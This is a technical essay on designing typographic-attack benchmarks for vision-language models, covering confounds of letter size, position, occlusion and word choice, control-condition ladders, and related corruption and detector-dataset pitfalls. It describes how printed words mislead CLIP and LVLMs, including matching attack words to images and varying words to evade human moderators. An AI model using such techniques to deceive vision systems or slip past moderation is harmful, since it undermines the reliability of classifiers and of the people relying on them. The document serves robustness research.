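Some scripts adjust the letter size to fit the word into a given width, so longer words get smaller letters. Azuma and Matsui did this in a second experiment on object detection, where a model has to label each object within a box. They printed a wrong name in every box, sized to take up less than 80% of the box's width. If the box is 100 pixels wide and a letter is on average half as wide as the font size, "cat" can have a font size of up to 53 pixels, but "refrigerator" can have only 13. If "cat" misleads the model more often, its larger letters may be the whole reason.

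Sampling the font size from a fixed range doesn't fully solve the problem, because some names won't fit at the larger sizes. In Courier, every character is 0.6 times as wide as the font size. If one point equals one pixel, as in most drawing software, a 224-pixel square fits nine characters across at 40 points and 18 at 20 points. "Golden retriever" has 16 characters including the space, so it fits only at 23 points or less. If the script resamples the size and font until the word fits, long names will end up smaller than short ones and appear less often in Courier.

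Text length also affects position, even when the script places the text at random. "Hippopotamus" in 32-pixel letters is about 192 pixels wide, so its left edge can be at most 32 pixels from the left side of the image. The word therefore always crosses the image's vertical midline, and the main object is usually near the middle. "Ox" is only 32 pixels wide and often lands in a corner. If long names cause more errors, it could be because they hide more of the object.

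### Position and covered objects

Text placed at fixed coordinates also covers more of the object in some classes than in others. It always covers part of an animal that fills the frame, but it may cover the head of a small bird in the middle of a lawn or miss the bird entirely. Photographs of the same class tend to have similar compositions, so averaging over a class doesn't remove this difference. A table of the most vulnerable classes could therefore largely reflect where photographers place their subjects.

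The ImageNet-T results show how much the layout of added text can lower accuracy even when a model doesn't read the words. Wang, Jia and colleagues also tested standard classifiers, which were trained on ImageNet labels, not captions. A standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% on clean images to 68.7% on ImageNet-T, but named the attack word on only 0.03% of the images. It therefore lost 7.5 points to covered pixels and stray edges. A standard ViT-B/32 lost 3.7 points, so the size of this side effect depends on the network. The CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder fell from 59.9% to 22.6% and named the attack word on 40.4% of the images.

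The side effect is much larger on small images. The same team made CIFAR-10-T by adding four copies of the word, instead of eight, to CIFAR-10 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide. The standard ResNet-50 got 13.9% right, slightly above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. It named the attack word on 8.2% of the images, roughly what would happen if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, so for this model the text had just made the object unrecognizable. The CLIP version named the attack word 99.4% of the time, which is clear evidence that it reads the text. But so little of the object is left in these images that they can hardly show whether a model relies more on the text than on the object.

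This side effect makes TypoD's strongest text position harder to interpret. That position, the cell in the second row and second column, touches the centre of the picture. Text there may work well because the model attends to the centre or because the text hides the object. A grid placed without regard to the object's location can't separate these explanations.

### The choice of word

To find out how much the word itself matters, Wang and colleagues, in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, printed each of the 579 single-word ImageNet labels on all 30,940 photographs in their test set, which makes almost 18 million altered images. They used the same colour and the same eight positions for every word.

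The targeted success rate was below 5% for the weakest group of words and above 20% for the strongest. A benchmark designer who tests only a few words can get a high or low rate by chance. Two benchmarks with different word lists may also give different results for the same model, even if they place and format the text identically.

A word's success also depends on the picture. Wang, Zhao and Larson measured the cosine similarity between the attack word and each clean image, and found that attacks succeeded more often as the similarity rose, for weak and strong words alike. This is because CLIP chooses the label most similar to the image. Suppose a clean picture of a clock has a similarity of 0.27 to "clock", 0.25 to "stopwatch" and 0.20 to "taxi", and that printing either wrong word raises the image's similarity to that word by 0.04 and changes nothing else. Printing "stopwatch" raises its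 similarity to 0.29, above "clock", so the attack succeeds, while printing "taxi" produces the same increase but reaches only 0.24, so the attack fails.

The team used this to design attacks on sets of images in which no word appears twice, since a human moderator might notice a repeated word. Matching words to images by similarity improved the success rate by 21% over random matching. Similarities calculated with CLIP also helped in attacks on InstructBLIP. Such matching helps an attacker, but in a benchmark it makes the score depend both on how far the text moves the image toward the wrong class and on how close the image already was to that class. Photographs that the model classified with high confidence were harder to attack, which is consistent with their starting further from the wrong class.

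ImageNet-Atr deliberately uses the names of similar classes as attack words. Cao and colleagues ran OpenAI's B/16 CLIP model on 1% of the evaluation images and recorded which wrong class it chose most often for each true class. Where they found no error for a class, they used the class name with the closest text vector. The 1% sample has only 500 photographs for 1,000 classes. At the model's accuracy of about 68%, that gives roughly 160 errors, so the attack words for at least about 840 classes must have been chosen by text similarity. This rule can also select near-synonyms, such as ImageNet's separate classes "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and predicting one for a picture of the other is barely an error.

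Using the name of the most similar class as the attack word also makes targeted success weaker evidence that the model read the text. If a model answers "goose" for a duck with "goose" written on it, it might have read the word, or the text might have covered the duck's head and left a picture that looks like a goose. Because every photograph of a class carries the same word, nobody can tell whether a high error rate comes from a difficult class or a strong attack word.

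The model that Cao and colleagues trained on images with text dropped 33 points on unusually difficult words, so this result shouldn't be compared directly with drops on sets that use random words.

### Text painted in by an image-editing model

An image-editing model takes a photograph and an instruction, and generates a new version of the picture. Liu and colleagues used one to make IN-100-Text, which has seven styles of text. The results can look more natural than text printed over the photograph by a script, because the model can adapt the lettering to the surfaces and light in the scene. But the script changes only the pixels under the letters and their outline, whereas an editing model can change any part of the picture.

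In IN-100-Text, the edits changed 16.3% of the image area on average, with a median of 11.5%. The mean is higher than the median, so a minority of the images must have changed much more than the rest. An eight-letter word in 30-pixel letters occupies a rectangle of about 120 by 30 pixels, which is 7% of a 224-pixel square, and the letters fill only part of that rectangle. Some of the additional change is probably intended, such as a sign added to hold the text. The edits may also alter a bird's plumage slightly, which can change the correct label when the dataset contains many similar species.

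A designer can measure unintended changes by comparing the clean and altered images outside the text region, and can exclude pairs that differ too much. Another option is to paste the edited text region into the original photograph. This keeps the rest of the photograph identical but may leave a visible seam around the text.

### A small design that separates the settings

The three ways to deal with these confounds are balancing, crossing and randomising. A designer can use all three on the 5,000 validation images of a version of ImageNet-100.

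Balancing gives every attack word the same mixture of images. The 100 classes are numbered from 0 to 99 in random order, and the images in each class from 1 to 50. Image *j* of class *i* then gets the name of class *i* + *j*, starting again at 0 after 99. For instance, image 3 of class 98 gets the name of class 1. Each name appears on exactly 50 images, each from a different class and none from its own. With independent random draws, each name would still appear 50 times on average, but the count would usually vary between about 36 and 64, and some classes would get more of the strong words than others. The random order matters because ImageNet lists related classes next to each other, so in the original order, images of dogs would mostly get the names of other dog breeds.

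Crossing means testing every level of one setting with every level of another. Suppose the designer prints each word in two letter sizes and gets these invented success rates:

| | 16-pixel letters | 32-pixel letters |
|---|---|---|
| Short names (up to 5 letters) | 30% | 50% |
| Long names (9 to 12 letters) | 20% | 40% |

A script that fits words to a fixed width would produce only short names in large letters and long names in small ones. If the success rates were 50% and 20%, the designer might conclude that short names are 30 points stronger. The full table, which covers both kinds of name at both sizes, shows that 20 of those points come from letter size and only 10 from the names. It also shows that larger letters help both kinds of name equally, which can't be determined from two cells. Even in the full table, name length is confounded with the area covered, because a longer name at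 the same letter size covers more of the picture.

The designer can cross position in the same way, by printing the word on the object in one copy of the photograph and beside it in another. ImageNet provides boxes around the objects in its validation photographs, so a script can place the word automatically. If the object fills the frame and leaves no room beside it, the designer has to leave that photograph out of both conditions so that they contain the same pictures.

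TypoD changes one setting at a time, which gives 49 versions per image (5 + 5 + 23 + 16). Testing all combinations would take 5 × 5 × 23 × 16 = 9,200 versions of each image, or more than 14 million pictures. CLIP can process that many, as the study of 579 words shows, but a large LVLM would be very slow. Testing two levels each of size, position and opacity takes only eight versions per image, and would still show whether, for example, low opacity matters more for small letters.

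For each photograph, the script randomly chooses the settings that aren't being studied, such as font and colour. It keeps them the same in all versions of that photograph so that they can't favour one condition over another. All models should be tested on the same saved files, because new random draws for each model would add differences unrelated to the models.

Randomising can't remove a side effect that every version shares. If the text covers part of the picture wherever it is placed, the average still includes the harm from covering, and a random position only spreads that harm more evenly over the classes.

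### Checking that the text is legible

The attack word must be legible to test whether models read it. The easiest check is to run text-recognition software on the altered images after reducing them to the model's input size, and record whether it finds the word. The designer can then calculate the accuracy drop separately for legible and illegible words. If the drop is 25 points for legible words and 3 for illegible ones, the model is probably reading the word. If the drops are 25 and 20, something else about the overlay is causing most of the drop. The same comparison would help explain the effect of TypoD's 6-pixel letters.

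The check should tolerate small spelling mistakes, because a model may respond to a word that it only partly recognises. In one example from Cao and colleagues, "goose" was printed on a picture of a duck, and a CLIP model confused the picture with the misspelling "goase". Software can also fail to read unusual lettering that a model recognises easily, so some of the words it misses may still have affected the model.

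People can judge the styled lettering that editing models produce better than text recognition software can, and they can also identify the object in the picture, which the software can't. If several people no longer recognise the object, the model's error on that picture is weak evidence about typographic attacks. Checking a few hundred images this way would show how often the text or the editing has hidden or altered the object.

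For LVLMs, the tester can also ask the model to transcribe the text in a separate question. İncidelen and colleagues found that models differ in how well they transcribe. A model may therefore seem robust only because it transcribes poorly, and its advantage could disappear with larger letters.

Removing all the images with illegible text biases the sample towards plainer photographs, because text is harder to read on busy backgrounds. The objects in these photographs may also be easier to recognise. The tester should also remove the clean version of each discarded image, state how many pairs were removed, and report the drop in accuracy for both the full set and the legible subset.

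## Does the word do the damage, or the patch that carries it?

Even when an attack word is legible, a model's error may have nothing to do with reading it. Suppose someone sticks the "taxi" note onto the clock face instead of beside it. The note hides part of the dial, so the model has less to recognise the clock by. It is also a bright rectangle with sharp edges, which is unusual in a picture of a clock and might look like an envelope. Writing of any kind is typical of certain ImageNet classes, such as menus, book jackets and web sites, and a model might give one of these answers for any picture with large letters. Finally, the letters spell the name of another class.

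Accuracy can fall because the patch covers pixels, looks odd, contains letter shapes or spells a meaningful word. The drop alone doesn't show which of these caused it. Separating them takes more than one control condition.

### A ladder of control conditions

In the table below, each version of the photograph changes one more thing about the note. The accuracies are invented.

| Version of the photograph | Accuracy (invented) | What differs from the row above |
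|---|---|---|
| Clean, no note | 90% | |
| Blank note | 86% | Covered pixels and the look of the note |
| Note with scrambled or mirrored letters | 83% | Ink, strokes and edges |
| Note with an unrelated real word ("soon") | 78% | The writing is a readable word |
| Note with a wrong class name ("taxi") | 55% | The word names a possible answer |
| Note with the correct class name ("clock") | 96% | The word names the right answer |

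The wrong class name lowers accuracy by 35 points in total. The note itself accounts for 4 of them, the strokes for 3, the presence of a readable word for 5, and the fact that the word names a wrong class for the other 23. This breakdown is valid only if the versions match in everything else, including the note, its position and the font, and the words should be about equally long, as "soon" and "taxi" are. Some words lower accuracy much more than others, so the tester also needs many words of each kind.

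Putting the correct name on the patch is an easy and informative test. The patch covers the same pixels with the same kind of letters, yet accuracy rises above its level on clean images. Damage to the picture can't explain an improvement, so the model must be getting information from the text.

The blank note combines two of the four causes, because it adds an odd patch and hides part of the clock. To separate them, the tester can put a blank note beside the clock, which keeps the patch but hides nothing important. The tester can also fill the note's original area with a texture that blends into the scene, which hides the same pixels without adding a conspicuous rectangle.

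### Why separate effects need not add up

The steps of the ladder always sum to the total drop, because each one starts where the previous one ended. But the size of a step depends on what is already in the picture. Suppose the tester also puts the "taxi" note beside the clock, and that a blank note there does no harm:

| Accuracy (invented) | Note beside the clock | Note on the clock |
|---|---|---|
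| Blank | 90% | 86% |
| "Taxi" | 75% | 55% |

Covering the clock lowers the score by 4 points when the note is blank and by 20 when it says "taxi". Adding the word lowers the score by 15 points when the note is beside the clock and by 31 when the note covers it. The separate effects, 4 and 15, add up to 19 points, but together they lower the score by 35. The other 16 points come from combining them, and no calculation can assign those points to one cause.

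CLIP chooses the label with the highest similarity to the picture, which makes such combinations likely. Suppose a clean picture has a similarity of 0.27 to "clock" and 0.20 to "taxi". Covering lowers the "clock" score to 0.25, and the word raises the "taxi" score to 0.26. Either change alone leaves "clock" ahead, by 0.25 to 0.20 with the covering and by 0.27 to 0.26 with the word, but both together put "taxi" ahead by 0.26 to 0.25.

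The effects of the note and the word can also overlap. If the blank note already makes the model fail on a picture, the word can't make it fail again, so the effects measured separately may add up to more than the total drop in accuracy. A designer who wants to know how much accuracy would return if the text no longer covered the object should therefore test that version directly rather than rely on the blank-note step.

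### What a blank note can and cannot show

A blank note shows how much accuracy falls without any writing. If accuracy falls by 4 points with a blank note and by 35 with a written one, covering part of the image is clearly not the main cause on its own. The other 31 points include any effect of reading the word, but also the effects of ink and edges and any interaction with covering.

The blank version also has to resemble the written one. Westerhoff and colleagues made blank versions of their photographed attacks by painting over the writing on the notes. This method doesn't work for text printed straight onto a photograph, because there is no note. A solid box the size of the text hides more of the picture than the letters do, since the picture shows between the strokes, so the box will usually exaggerate the effect of covering. A blanked-out area can also itself push a model towards particular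 classes.

Some testers use a blank patch to decide which images count. Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, mask the area where the text or graphic will go and discard every image that the model then gets wrong. Their success rate is

ASR = images that pass the mask test and are given the target class ÷ images that pass the mask test

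This removes the cases in which covering alone causes the error. The remaining successes can still depend on covering, so it doesn't follow that they are due solely to the added item, as Qraitem and colleagues conclude. In the similarities above, the clock picture passes the mask test at 0.25 to 0.20, but the word then succeeds only because the mask's area is covered. The filter also favours images that are easy to recognise, and keeps a different set for each model and each position.

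### Mirrored and scrambled letters

Mirroring an overlay's text makes it illegible but changes almost nothing else about it. In *CLIP in Mirror*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) flipped attacked pictures from left to right as part of a defence. They flipped the whole picture, so the text stayed over the same part of the object. The flip itself barely affects CLIP, lowering its average accuracy on ten clean datasets from 61.6% to 61.4%. The attacked versions followed Azuma and Matsui's recipe, which places a wrong class name at random. The table gives the drops in accuracy in points, each measured against clean pictures facing the same way.

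| Photographs | Drop with readable text | Drop with mirrored text |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 38.3 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet | 22.8 | 10.0 |
| Car models | 38.1 | 23.8 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 27.0 | 9.7 |

On average, a little over a third of the drop remained when the text was backwards. Readable text causes almost the same drop on the satellite images and the car images, but for very different reasons. A satellite picture of a forest looks much the same all over, so hiding a strip of it does little harm, and nearly the whole drop depends on the text being legible. Car models differ in small details and have long names, so the text probably hides much of what the classifier needs to tell them apart.

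Mirroring almost stops CLIP from recognising the words. When Wang, Yang and colleagues asked CLIP to identify the text instead of the object in photographs of labelled items, it was right 36.4% of the time with normal text and 0.6% with mirrored text. A mirrored word could still slightly influence CLIP without becoming its top answer. Letters such as A, H, M, O and T look the same in a mirror, and so do words such as "mom". The 9.7 points may therefore slightly overstate the harm done without CLIP reading the word.

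The same team printed palindromes such as "radar" and "eye" on pictures from three of the datasets. Accuracy fell by about 25 points, compared with 28 for wrong class names. A real word only works as an unrelated control if the model can't give it as an answer, and the palindromes may not have met that condition. Clean accuracy was also slightly lower in the test with 26 palindromes than in one with only five, which suggests that the palindromes had been added to the list of possible answers. If so, they were wrong class names too, and the result isn't evidence that unrelated words do nearly as much harm as class names.

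Scrambling destroys the letters themselves. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, used Fourier phase randomisation, which treats the shape of the lettering as a sum of waves and shifts each wave at random without changing its strength. This leaves a textured patch in the same place and colour, with similar amounts of coarse and fine detail but no recognisable strokes. Comparing the effects of mirrored and scrambled text would show whether letter shapes do any harm beyond that of a busy texture.

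LVLMs seem to be less affected than CLIP by everything about the added text except its meaning. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026, *QuISE*) edited the text area of 600 attacked pictures and asked two LVLMs the same questions. Average accuracy was 88.9% on the clean pictures and 57.1% under attack. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, lowering its contrast or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Changing or removing its meaning raised accuracy to 86.6%.

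That last figure averages five edits: a vaguer word ("object" for "pen"), meaningless characters, partly corrupted letters, a blank patch, and deletion of the text. It therefore doesn't give accuracy at each step of the ladder, but it is about 2 points below clean accuracy, so no single edit can be more than about 12 points below clean accuracy unless another edit scored above it. The contrast with CLIP is only a rough one, because a note beside an object hides less of it than a word printed at random across it.

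Lu and colleagues also found, on 1,810 pictures, that replacement words did more harm if they were relevant to the question. Among words that were not, it hardly mattered whether they suited the picture. A control word therefore has to be unrelated to the question. "Blue" may be a harmless control for "What is this object?" but not for "What colour is this object?"

### The precedent in psychology

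Psychologists have worked on the same problem in people since at least the 1970s. In a picture–word interference experiment, researchers time how long a person takes to name a picture with text printed on it. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* describes four standard conditions. The text can be the picture's own name (congruent), a meaningless string such as XXXXX (neutral), the name of something similar (semantic), or an unrelated word. People answer fastest in the congruent condition, and more slowly with a semantically related word than with the neutral string.

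The choice of words can isolate several influences at once. *Lesions to Lateral Prefrontal Cortex Impair Lexical Interference Control in Word Production* paired a picture of a carrot with "radish", which is related in meaning, "castle", which begins with the same sounds, the unrelated word "stamp", or XXX. The researchers matched the words for length and for how common they are. Designers of typographic test sets rarely choose words this carefully.

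Psychologists do not agree on what counts as a "neutral" condition, which matters for image models too. *How the speed of word finding depends on ventral tract integrity in primary progressive aphasia* used a row of Xs as long as the related word. *Attention for speaking* used the name of another picture in the experiment, from a different category. Because that name was also a possible answer, the equivalent in a typographic test would be a wrong class name.

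*The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task* discusses how the choice of baseline affects the related Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. In several experiments, people named the colour more slowly for a neutral word such as "PRESS" than for a row of Xs. Using Xs as the baseline therefore makes the harm from conflicting words look larger and the help from matching words look smaller. The choice has the same effect in the invented ladder. Measured from scrambled letters, the drop with "taxi" is 28 points and the gain with "clock" is 13, compared with 23 and 18 when measured from "soon". The gap between "clock" and "taxi" is 41 points with either baseline.

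Many tests of models report only the gap in accuracy between cases where image and text agree and cases where they conflict. On one group of tasks in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025), average accuracy was 85.2% when they agreed and 56.7% when they conflicted. Because both conditions contain text, most side effects of adding it cancel out. But without a neutral condition, nobody can tell how much of the 28.5-point gap arises because conflicting text lowers accuracy and how much because matching text raises it.

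In the Stroop task, the word doesn't cover anything, because it is the object whose colour the model has to name. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used 100 such images. The ink matched the written colour in 10 and conflicted with it in 90, and most models did much worse on the conflicting ones. But the question, "What color is the word in this image?", is ambiguous, and the size of the effect depended strongly on the wording for Qwen2-VL-7B. A model may therefore name the written colour because it misunderstood the task, not because it failed to see the ink.

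### Picture–word interference in CLIP

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, applied the psychologists' design to CLIP. They printed each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures from two neuroscience experiments, making 41,100 images. Of the words, 12 name broad categories such as "animal" and 138 name specific ones such as "dog". The words were red with a white outline, centred on the picture and sized to leave most of the object visible.

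CLIP then had to choose either among the 12 broad names or among the 138 specific ones. The team counted how often the added word changed the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was correct. They also counted how many of the new answers fitted the word. For the word "dog", a fitting answer was "dog", or "animal" if only broad names were available.

| Possible answers | Printed word | Answers that changed | Changed answers that fit the word |
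|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Broad | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Specific | Specific | 74.0% | 93.5% |
| Specific | Broad | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Broad | Specific | 28.3% | 36.3% |

In the first two rows, the printed word is itself a possible answer, so the model only has to recognise the string. In the other two rows, the printed word is not one of the possible answers. "Dog" and "animal" have no spelling in common, yet 36.3% of the changed broad answers fitted the specific word, compared with less than 10% if the model had switched at random. This is good evidence that CLIP uses something about the word's meaning.

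But most of the changed answers in those two rows did not fit the word. These mismatched answers occurred on about 22% of all images in the third row and 18% in the fourth, and covering and general disruption could explain them. A control experiment with nonsense text is consistent with this. Printing "animal" changed 57.7% of the answers, the invented words "atipol" and "alipil" changed 26.6% and 28.5%, and the random string "mzwxnmsczp" changed 18.2%. So a string of letters changes some answers even if it spells nothing. The differences between these rates are only approximate, because the experiment used just one or two strings of each kind, the random one was longer, and both invented words share letters with "animal". The experiment also had no blank patch, so it can't show how much of the 18.2% comes from covering.

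Lemesle and colleagues added the printed word to every candidate caption, such as "the word dog written over a picture of a cat", so that the word no longer favoured one answer as strongly. With specific words and specific answers, the share of answers CLIP changed fell from 74.0% to 34.9%.

Unlike people, CLIP did not seem more easily misled by words related to the picture. The team measured relatedness with Word2Vec, a model that represents words as vectors based on the words that appear near them in text. The distributions of relatedness were about the same whether or not CLIP's answer changed. The team concluded that CLIP represents written words separately from pictured objects. This result seems to conflict with Wang, Zhao and Larson's finding that attacks succeed more often when the word is already similar to the picture. But their similarity measure used CLIP's own vectors, which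 directly determine its answer, while Word2Vec does not take the particular photograph into account. In two of the four conditions, 74% or more of the answers changed, which also limited how much difference relatedness could make.

A second argument for separate representations is that printing "animal" on all the pictures made them more alike but had no special effect on the pictures of animals. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if a word adds the same large vector to every picture, the resulting similarity can hide a smaller effect specific to animals.

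### Recognising a word and knowing what it means

An ordinary typographic attack only requires the image encoder to map the letters t-a-x-i to the place where the text encoder puts "taxi". The model doesn't need a concept of a taxi, so a test for meaning has to separate meaning from spelling.

Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built a dataset called ToT for this purpose. It contains synonyms, such as "sofa" and "couch", which share a meaning but look different, and paronyms, such as "house" and "horse", which look alike but differ in meaning. A model's internal vectors for paronyms should lie close together if they follow the look of a word, while those for synonyms should lie close together if they follow its meaning.

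Wang and Ma compared the layers of vision-language models in this way and also measured each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which its vectors vary. A crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its surface has an intrinsic dimension of two. In the early layers, spelling and meaning competed. In the later layers, the intrinsic dimension fell and the models separated meanings better, but mostly because they separated spellings better. Clear separation by meaning emerged only in the final block of layers. In their plain-language summary, Wang and Ma report that further training of this block makes the model more robust to typographic attacks.

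This narrows the claim that models read the attack but doesn't refute it. CLIP's answer depends on the encoder's final output, so meaning that appears in the last block can still affect the answer. Most of the network, though, is better described as recognising the word's spelling than as understanding the word.

Gjølbye and colleagues found that spelling dominates even in the final layer of a CLIP model. They printed 1,481 words and 80 invented ones on 96 backgrounds, subtracted the response to scrambled lettering, and looked for each word's ten nearest neighbours. In 150 test items, they compared a word with a synonym and with a word that differs by one letter, such as "torch" with "flashlight" and "touch". The synonym was among the ten neighbours 20% of the time and the lookalike 85% of the time. The nearest neighbour of "petrol" was "patrol". Still, ten words chosen at random would include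 the synonym less than 1% of the time, so the model does represent some meaning. These vectors come from just before the step that makes them comparable with text, and that step might bring out more of the meaning.

Their main finding is that the two largest DINOv3 models, which were trained on images without captions, placed a country's capital among its ten nearest neighbours 60% of the time, slightly more often than CLIP did. Wang and Ma had found that the meaning of printed words did not affect the predictions of the earlier DINOv2. A tester who needs a model that can't read, to measure the harm done by the overlay alone, can therefore no longer assume that every model trained without captions is suitable.

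### Attacks without the class name

Qraitem and colleagues showed that an attack doesn't need the class name, or even any text. They extracted about 87,000 pieces of text and graphics from a web dataset, removed any text that exactly matched a class name, and searched for items that made a model more likely to assign pictures to a chosen class. On separate test pictures, single items succeeded up to 90% of the time. Text worked best, followed by graphics containing text and then graphics without any. Combining text with a graphic brought the rate close to 100% in some cases. Some of the tasks had only two answers, such as smiling or not smiling, which makes high rates easier to reach.

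Much of the text that "doesn't match" is close to the class name. "Senors" worked for the class "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan", which suggests that the models can read misspelled words. "Retirement" also worked for "senior", which requires some knowledge of how the two words are related. But no reading was involved when red-and-white designs without text pushed pictures towards "Japan", presumably because the designs resemble the flag.

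This limits what targeted success can prove. Wang, Zhao and Larson say the targeted rate measures how far the text pulls an image in its "exact semantic direction". When there are many classes, a high rate does show that the added item points to a particular class. But a flag-like logo can do that without any words, so the rate needs the same controls as the accuracy drop.

For the clock, the tester could measure how often the model answers "taxi" with each version of the note. Suppose the rates are 1% for a blank note, 1% for a mirrored "taxi", 2% for "soon" and 40% for "taxi". The model then clearly recognises the word. If a "cab" note gives 25% and a "tax" note only 3%, the model has responded to the meaning. If those two rates are swapped, it has mostly responded to the spelling.

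## What have corruption, texture and background tests shown about unintended changes?

Besides printing words on photographs, researchers have tested models by adding noise to images, giving objects the texture of something else, pasting objects onto new backgrounds and blacking out parts of the picture. These alterations all change more than the factor under study, and later work has measured how much some of the extra changes matter. Several of the checks used in that work would apply equally well to printed text.

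### ImageNet-C and JPEG compression

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which became the usual test of how well image classifiers work on poor-quality images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, including several types of noise and blur, snow, fog, low contrast and pixelation. Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph.

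The score for each corruption compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, an influential early network. If E₁ to E₅ are a model's error rates at the five levels, then

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for the model) ÷ (the same sum for AlexNet)

Corruption error is a model's errors divided by AlexNet's. For Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet, so its corruption error is 80%. The division puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale. It also reduces the influence of any side effect that harms all models about equally.

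Compression is one unintended change, and it harms some models more than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their altered images as lightly compressed JPEG files, and noted that an image with added noise therefore also has some compression damage. In the causal graph of Drenkow and colleagues, a noisy JPEG combines an intervention on the sensor with one on the rendering. JPEG splits an image into small blocks and stores the fine detail in each block less precisely than the broad variation. Noise contains a lot of fine detail, so compression can change it considerably without a visible difference.

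Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, compared noisy images held in memory with noisy images saved as JPEGs, using an Inception-v3 network that they had trained on noisy images. When they added the strongest Gaussian noise in memory and fed the images to the network without saving them, it classified 57% correctly. On the released JPEG files with the same type and level of noise, it classified 10% correctly. In one example, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%, though a person can hardly tell the two images apart.

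The table compares this network with one that had ordinary training. The accuracies are averages over the five levels of severity.

| Type of noise | Ordinary network, in memory | Noise-trained network, in memory | Ordinary network, JPEG files | Noise-trained network, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Shot | 38.7% | 67.5% | 34.3% | 38.8% |
| Impulse | 38.0% | 66.4% | 34.7% | 37.7% |

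On images kept in memory, training on noise adds 27 to 29 points. On the released JPEGs it adds only 3 to 5, so anyone who used just those files would conclude that the training hardly helps. For light fog, the ordinary network scores higher than the noise-trained one on the in-memory images (67.3% to 65.1%) but lower on the JPEGs (61.3% to 62.9%).

Ford and colleagues attribute the whole difference to compression, but image size may also contribute. Inception-v3 usually takes images 299 pixels wide. The standard ImageNet-C files are 224 pixels wide, though Hendrycks and Dietterich also released a larger edition for Inception networks. If Ford and colleagues used the standard files, enlarging them would have changed the noise too. Saving the in-memory images as JPEGs at their existing size and testing them again would separate the effect of compression from that of image size.

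The sensible control of compressing the clean photographs in the same way might have missed most of this problem. ImageNet's photographs are already JPEGs, so another round of light compression probably does them little harm. The large loss comes from compressing noise, and only for a network trained on uncompressed noise. To detect it, a tester needs both clean and noisy images, each with and without compression.

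In dataset notes reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, ImageNet-C's designers strongly recommend using the released JPEGs rather than corruptions computed in memory, so that everyone tests on identical images. That is a good reason to release fixed files, but a lossless format would also achieve it, using more storage. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images would need roughly 560 gigabytes. A typographic test with 5,000 images would need less than one gigabyte, so its designers have little reason to use JPEG.

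### Real photographs and generated images

File format has caused even more trouble in tests of detectors, models that try to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined GenImage, a dataset that combines ImageNet's photographs with about as many images from eight generators. The photographs are JPEGs, mostly saved at quality 96, while the generated images are PNGs, which lose no detail. A detector can therefore separate the two groups by traces of JPEG compression.

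When the team compressed the generated test images, even at a quality of 95, detectors classified many of them as photographs. Compression might have caused this by erasing the traces left by the generator, so the team also tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such traces. A detector trained on images from the generator Midjourney classified 80.5% of these photographs as real. After compression, it classified 94.8% as real at a quality of 95, 98.9% at 90 and all of them at 60. Damage from compression can't explain why the detector got better at recognising photographs, so it must have been using compression as evidence that an image was real.

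The generated images and the photographs also differ in size. Each generator produces square images of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels wide, while the photographs vary. The detectors resize every image to 224 pixels, which leaves traces that depend on how much the image was resized. After the team removed the difference in compression, detectors still tended to do worse on photographs about as large as the generated images in their training data. One detector trained on 128-pixel images from the generator BigGAN made most of its errors on very small photographs.

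Grommelt and colleagues then built training sets in which photographs and generated images had the same compression, similar sizes and the same number of images per class. With these sets, average accuracy over all the generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 detector and from 74.1% to 85.8% for a second network, even though the number of training images fell from about 320,000 to 75,000. Accuracy instead fell by about 7 points for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion images and tested on Wukong, another generator with 512-pixel output, which makes sense if the shared image size had helped the old detectors.

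The 11-point gain doesn't show how much harm each difference had done, because the new procedure changed compression, size, cropping and class balance at once. It also compressed the PNG test images. Matching compression alone had improved accuracy across generators only slightly.

Later detector papers check for this problem. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports separate results for compressed and uncompressed photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a version of GenImage with 5,000 real images and 5,000 generated images whose JPEG quality is close to that of the real ones. It also tests on images generated from automatic descriptions of real photographs, so that the real and generated images have similar content.

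### Are the old corruptions still unfamiliar?

*Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) points out that ImageNet-C scores don't always predict how models handle naturally occurring changes. A newer problem is that many models have probably seen such corruptions in training. Most of the networks researchers tested in 2019 had been trained only on ImageNet's photographs, so strong noise and artificial fog were new to them. Models like CLIP learn from web images, many of which are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. If CLIP does better on ImageNet-C than an older network, it may be better at handling unfamiliar images, or it may just have seen more of these corruptions in training.

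Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, support the second explanation with three kinds of evidence. They easily found images in the web collection LAION that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Current models also score high on ImageNet-C but much lower on the team's new test, LAION-C. Finally, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two sets of image vectors, was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

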